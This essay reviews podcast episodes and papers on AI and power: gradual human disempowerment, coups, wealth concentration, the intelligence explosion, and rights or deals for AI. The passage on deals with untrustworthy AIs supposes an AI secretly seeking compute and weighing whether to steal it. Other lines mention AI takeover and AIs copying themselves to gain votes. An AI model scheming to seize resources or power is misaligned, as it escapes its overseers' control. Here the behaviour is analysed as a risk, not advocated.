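People could lose influence without anyone planning it. A firm might replace its accountants because AI is cheaper, or a ministry its clerks because AI is faster. Each decision may be sensible, and a firm that refuses may lose its customers to competitors. But much of people's influence comes from being needed. Employers listen to workers who might leave, and governments listen to citizens whose work pays for the state. According to 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud and his co-authors argue that this influence could disappear even if we learned to make AI do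 what we want.

He compares people's position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, as Wiblin recounts. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison shows that a group can lose its position without being overthrown. It is also a little reassuring, since plenty of aristocrats stayed rich. Duvenaud's forecast is darker. If people's only income came from the state, he expects many would become full-time activists, competing to win more money for their own group. They might also have to justify using resources to keep humans alive at all, when the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic digital beings.

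Whether this is inevitable, the question in the title of Douglas's episode, depends mostly on competition. If a country that keeps people in charge falls behind its rivals, it won't keep them in charge for long. But people still have votes and bargaining power today, and could use them to secure a share of AI companies or of the tax on their profits before their work loses its value. Ownership on paper might not be enough, because property rights could erode too, as Duvenaud discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. Davidson is more hopeful. He told The Cognitive Revolution that governments could hand their work to AIs that preserve the balance of power, report abuses and are harder to intimidate than human officials. This would protect people's right to vote and might make democracy sturdier than it is now, but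 governments still wouldn't need people for anything except their votes.

### A government that doesn't need its citizens

Suppose an elected government taxes AI companies instead of workers, and everyone lives on a payment from the state. Elections continue, no AI has a secret loyalty and nobody breaks the law, so no safeguard against coups detects a problem, but a general strike would no longer hurt the government.

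Davidson and colleagues list this case among the conditions that make coups and the slow erosion of democracy more likely. They compare it to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil money tend to become less accountable because they don't have to keep taxpayers content. If the president in this example later postponed an election, the public would have few ways left to resist.

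The two dangers have different causes, but one can make the other more likely. They still need different policies, because auditing an AI for hidden loyalties doesn't change where a government gets its income, and a fair tax system won't expose a hidden loyalty.

The distinction could be even less clear if a company took power. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues describe a firm with a monopoly on advanced AI that grows faster than the country around it. Eventually it could buy most of the country's resources and become the government in practice, without violence or breaking the law. This path, which they left out of their main analysis, fits neither category well because the firm may want power but gets it through ordinary business.

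### Who would own the wealth?

Full automation could also concentrate wealth. Stanford economist Phil Trammell discussed this on 3 March 2026. According to Forethought's notes, he thinks the French economist Thomas Piketty, who warned of runaway inequality, was probably wrong about the past but right about the future.

His reason is that full automation turns capital and labour into "gross substitutes". The formula that the previous section used for chips and researchers shows what this means. Let K now be machines and L human work. If both earn what they add to production, the owners' share of income is

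K^ρ / (K^ρ + L^ρ)

Suppose that owners and workers each start with half of all income, and the number of machines grows 100-fold. If ρ is −0.5, machines are of little use without people to run them. Workers become scarce, wages rise sharply, and the owners' share falls to 9%. If ρ is 0.5, machines can largely replace people, and the owners' share rises to 91%. Capital and labour are gross substitutes whenever ρ is above 0.

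In the first case, growing wealth tends to reduce inequality by raising wages. In the second, a family's fortune depends on what it already owns and how much it saves. Suppose two families start equally rich and earn 10% a year on their wealth. If one reinvests 80% of its income and the other 20%, the first will be about 17 times richer after 50 years. Trammell therefore expects inheritance and family dynasties to matter far more. Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones, presumably because cheap workers would no longer attract investors.

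Still, none of this happens automatically. A state could tax large fortunes if its politicians didn't depend on the people who own that wealth. The episode also covers how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, which could show whether the change has begun.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The same reasoning applies to countries. Davidson has written about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world after AGI, and he and MacAskill discussed this in their January 2026 episode on the industrial explosion.

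A lead matters much more if growth speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If both economies double every 12 months, the leader always stays twice as large. But if successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the leader is nearly nine times as large after less than two years. The follower could close the gap once the leader reached physical limits, so a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance only if the leader uses it to hold others back. Davidson and colleagues mention that it might do this by developing new weapons, stopping other countries from building powerful AI, or claiming the solar energy available in space, among other ways.

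Davidson doubts that America would go that far while it stays democratic. Many Americans value trade and their allies, he said on AXRP, and competing companies would sell AI abroad at reasonable prices. A dictator could force all those companies to charge as much as possible, so a coup in the leading country would endanger other countries too. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, which would make it risky to rely on democracies staying ahead.

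### Is "power concentration" the right idea?

Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann opened their conversation of 12 December 2025 by discussing when centralising power can be good, and whether "checks and balances" would be a better way to frame the problem.

A single national AI project would concentrate power, but Davidson and colleagues accept that it could also reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Davidson even thinks a carefully designed project could lower the risk of a coup, because AI companies now face so few constraints. He would still prefer several well-regulated companies. On this view, having someone who can stop the people in charge matters most.

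Checks and balances don't cover everything either, since ten rival AI companies could keep each other in check while the public had no influence over any of them. Hadshar worries about more than coups. According to Qureshi's summary of another interview, Hadshar's concern is that deliberate power grabs, growing economic inequality and a weakening ability to understand the world would reinforce each other. People who have lost their economic leverage are less able to resist a power grab, and may not recognise one in time.

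She and Ammann also discussed how hard it is to tell who actually holds power. Duvenaud's figurehead king, for example, kept his crown and palace but not his power. The practical steps they discussed included transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which would help against a plot inside a company but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needs them.

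## Preparing for a world with superintelligence

Very fast technological progress could bring other dangers besides a coup. Will MacAskill discussed some of them on ForeCast on 18 March 2025, drawing on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), his paper with Fin Moorhouse. They argue that AI could produce a century of progress in ten years, and that people should prepare for some of the consequences now instead of leaving them to a later superintelligence.

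### A century in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models increases about 2.5-fold and better software lets the same chips run about ten times as many equally good copies. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the same rate as the AI workforce.

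To work out how much research a century of progress would take, they use a formula from the economics of growth:

g = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here g is the speed at which technology improves, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the power of −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Making progress ten times as fast would require an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, ten times today's rate, to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620, times today's level.

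In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and there is no software explosion. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By the formula, this is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present pace.

Research also takes experiments, which need equipment and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, still leaving a thousandfold margin. This margin depends on their assumption that extra thinking can always partly make up for a lack of laboratory work, which is the same assumption as ρ = 0 in the earlier discussion of chips. If ρ is below 0, there is a ceiling on what extra thinking can achieve, and the spare thousandfold would add almost nothing. They reply that AI would design much better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that robots could eventually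 staff more laboratories. These changes would raise the ceiling, but the increase would partly depend on how fast laboratories could be built.

The century's progress would also be uneven. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that mathematics could advance quickly while an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would still take 70 years. He also said that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, don't share many of his views on AI.

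MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this pace mainly because people and institutions wouldn't speed up with the technology. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, they note, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects the intelligence explosion to be too fast and recommends slowing it.

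The paper calls a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Apart from AI takeover and coups, these challenges include new weapons, mass persuasion, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized lethal drone for every person alive. A country that reached the resources of the solar system first could dominate other countries without attacking them. AI companies would have a financial reason to train their systems to deny having feelings, whether or not the systems had any.

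### Which problems can wait?

Someone could accept all this and still work only on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. They could argue that the other challenges won't matter if a superintelligence turns against us, and that an aligned one can solve them better than we can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is right for drug discovery. If AI will soon search for drugs far faster than people can, a chemist who spends years looking for promising molecules by hand will help only the patients who need new drugs before then.

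They think preventing power grabs can't be left to superintelligence. Someone could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore democracy. The best time to prevent a power grab may also be early, while people don't know who would benefit. Almost everyone in America might now agree that no small group should control the government, but the likely winners will have more reason to object once they know who they are.

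The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose America and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Both could gain by agreeing that the winner of the race to superintelligence will share power, but they would need to agree before the race ends, because afterward the winner would have no reason to sign.

The winner might have little reason to keep an old promise. An early agreement is therefore most useful if it makes a change that the winner can't easily undo, such as where the data centres are or which orders military AI will refuse. For some problems, people can compromise by acting now to postpone the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, so that superintelligence could help to work out the rules first.

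The July and October 2026 episodes on philanthropy discuss a similar choice for donors, who can give now or save their money to spend on AI labour later. According to Forethought, the money they save could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold before they spend it.

### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill returned on 4 August 2025 to discuss *Better Futures*, his series of essays on whether avoiding catastrophe is enough. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* sets out the basic model:

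value of the future = S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that we get through this century without a catastrophe, such as human extinction, that destroys nearly all of the future's value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

MacAskill's example uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and the future's value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise F to 1 and the future's value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

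The ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), so it is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. The table gives MacAskill's example and three other pairs of values from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The final row is for someone who fears catastrophe but expects survivors to do well.

| S | F | Gain from perfect flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
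| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The result depends heavily on F being low. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its worst flaws could seem like utopia and still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks a rich, free and peaceful world would be nearly as good as possible will choose a much higher F. This is mostly a disagreement about values, so better forecasts of AI won't settle it.

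Flourishing may also be very hard to change, which Forethought presents as the strongest argument against the approach. One government can stockpile masks for a pandemic on its own, but rules about space or the rights of AIs may need many governments to agree. New fields of research also take years to produce anything useful, and superintelligence may arrive first. If progress on flourishing were 36 times harder to make, the advantage in MacAskill's example would disappear. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority, which is much easier to defend than a claim based on the ratio alone.

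Forethought adds an argument that saving the world may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. For example, there could be two equally likely worlds, a well-run one with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected F falls to 1.9%. The argument is fair for a last-minute rescue, but it applies less to preventing catastrophe through better government, which might also improve F.

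### An Intelsat for AGI

Rose Hadshar discussed a way for countries to share control of AGI in March 2025 and again on 27 January 2026. Her model is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a jointly owned satellite business. Countries' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States started with more than half of the votes.

According to Forethought, Hadshar's version would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. America would lead a coalition, and the January episode covers which membership and voting rules might make this work. Allies would presumably get a share of the benefits and some say in the project, while America would get money, chips and political support. The voting rules could matter a lot, since Hadshar also considers the chance that the first developer of AGI effectively becomes a world government.

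But America had a better reason to share satellites than it would have to share AGI. An international phone call needs a ground station at both ends, so Intelsat was worth little without other members. A country with AGI could use it alone. Allies that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines have bargaining power now, but could lose it if AGI helped America make its own.

### Tools that help people decide

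Lizka Vaintrob's episode in April 2025 was about developing protective AI tools sooner. Companies will build whatever sells, so the tools that would help society handle fast change may come late. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that collecting the right data, or removing rules that stop governments from buying AI, could bring a useful tool forward by a few months. During an intelligence explosion, those months might determine whether the tool arrives before the problem it is meant to solve.

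There is some evidence that such tools can work. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But the same ability to persuade could spread false beliefs.

Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed more tools on 15 April 2026, including systems that track how reliable a source has been, negotiate for people or inspect weapons. For example, two rival countries could let an AI inspect their missile sites, report only whether each side was keeping to a treaty, and delete everything else it had seen, so that neither country would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

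The pair also considered whether tools for cooperation would lead to collusion. A system that lets two governments trust each other could also let two companies fix prices, or help coup plotters make sure none of them backs out. Developers could restrict who uses the tools, but then somebody would have to decide which groups may cooperate.

### Rights and deals for AI

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein discussed rights for AI systems in July 2025. If an AI does what its owner wants, the law can control it by punishing the owner. That doesn't work if the AI has goals of its own. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should give these AIs rights and duties, so that they have a reason to behave well.

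Lukas Finnveden's December 2025 episode was about making deals with AIs that people can't trust. Suppose an AI wants computing power for a project of its own. It thinks it has a 5% chance of stealing a huge amount, and a 95% chance that its developers will catch and delete it. If they promise it a modest amount for admitting what it wants, and it believes them, it may prefer the deal. Legal rights could help, because an AI that can own property and sue would rely less on its developers' good faith.

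MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same attraction, but warn that greater freedom would leave AIs in a stronger position if they tried to take over. Political rights would be particularly risky, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, most of the power would go to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.

### Viatopia against liberalism

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill writes that almost nobody has described a good world after superintelligence. He proposes viatopia, a society that can find its own way to a near-best future, with a very low risk of extinction, room for many moral views and a thoughtful way of making major decisions. Goldstein and Salib quote his formal definition, which requires the society's expected value to be at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. His earlier figures, an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best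 feasible one if we survive, put our current expected value at 8%.

When Salib and Goldstein returned to ForeCast on 31 July 2026, they defended markets and democracy as the better guide. Their paper tests the 50% threshold with an example. A small group of well-meaning people could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. If the country stays liberal instead, it is certain to reach 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it offers the only chance of viatopia.

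The example shows that a threshold makes a poor goal, but it doesn't mean MacAskill would choose the coup, because his S × F model ranks options by expected value and he has repeatedly called for safeguards against power grabs.

Their objection to the "long reflection" is stronger. MacAskill and Toby Ord have each proposed this as a period in which a safe society works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that spending many centuries on it could be worthwhile. But an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, which would transform society long before the reflection ended. To prevent that, someone would have to hold back growth, and perhaps ban space settlement and new AI. It is hard to see how a government could enforce such limits for centuries and remain liberal.

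Goldstein and Salib's positive case relies on what leaders must do to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a thousand supporters can buy their loyalty with houses and jobs, but a president who needs 50 million votes can't afford that and can win support more cheaply with roads, schools and research. This would still be true in a much richer society, as long as leaders needed votes. But according to Forethought, Salib and Goldstein think AGI could make autocracy more competitive, since rulers would no longer need human supporters. Their argument therefore gives a better explanation of why democracies serve their citizens than of why democracies would last.

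They also reject the comparison between a state that taxes AI and one that relies on oil revenue. A government that owns its oil wells can ignore its citizens, but a government that taxes privately owned AI depends on the owners, who could refuse to pay or halt production. Even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government to take its profits. This argument is good where many people own AI or elections still decide who governs, but weaker if the company also supplies the army.

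Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but didn't foresee how liberal institutions would respond. Wages rose, and democracies built welfare states. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming a trend will continue until it ends in disaster. But workers in Marx's time could strike, and that may have been one reason governments responded.

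The two sides have a more practical disagreement about space. MacAskill fears that whoever reaches its resources first will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners rarely stay dominant, because trade moves resources to the people who can make the best use of them. They mention Standard Oil, which no longer dominates its industry. However, the American government broke up Standard Oil, and no government has that kind of authority over countries racing into space.

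### Handing decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein has less faith in human judgement. In his episode of 4 September 2026, he argued that locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that leaving the future without deliberate direction would be barely better. People could instead hand the most important decisions to AIs they trust to do moral philosophy, through elected AI representatives or political rights for digital minds. He and Moorhouse also discussed whether people should be able to take back control.

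The plan depends on knowing that an AI is good at philosophy. People can check a mathematical proof they couldn't have discovered, but there is no agreed way to check an answer about what makes a life good. Besides the AI-designed tests, which Moorhouse doubts would work well enough, Adelstein considers training several AIs to weigh evidence differently and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions.

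Moorhouse's doubt seems reasonable. An AI that gave too little weight to animal suffering might write a test with the same flaw, pass it, and use it to train the next AI. Agreement between several AIs would be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing. People could judge the answers themselves, but Adelstein points out that they would tend to reject conclusions that seemed weird. That would remove many of the errors, but also any moral discoveries, which are his reason for handing over decisions.

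Goldstein and Salib would let an AI philosopher argue for its conclusions in public but give it no special power to impose them. They admit it might not persuade many people. On ForeCast, they said they would rather give the vote to AIs with their own values than defer to a superintelligence.

That could also lead to a handover to AIs. Adelstein argues that if digital minds deserve political rights and vastly outnumber humans, democratic principles may require one. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI voters who can easily reproduce could break democracy, so their alternative depends on rules for which AIs can vote and how to count their copies.
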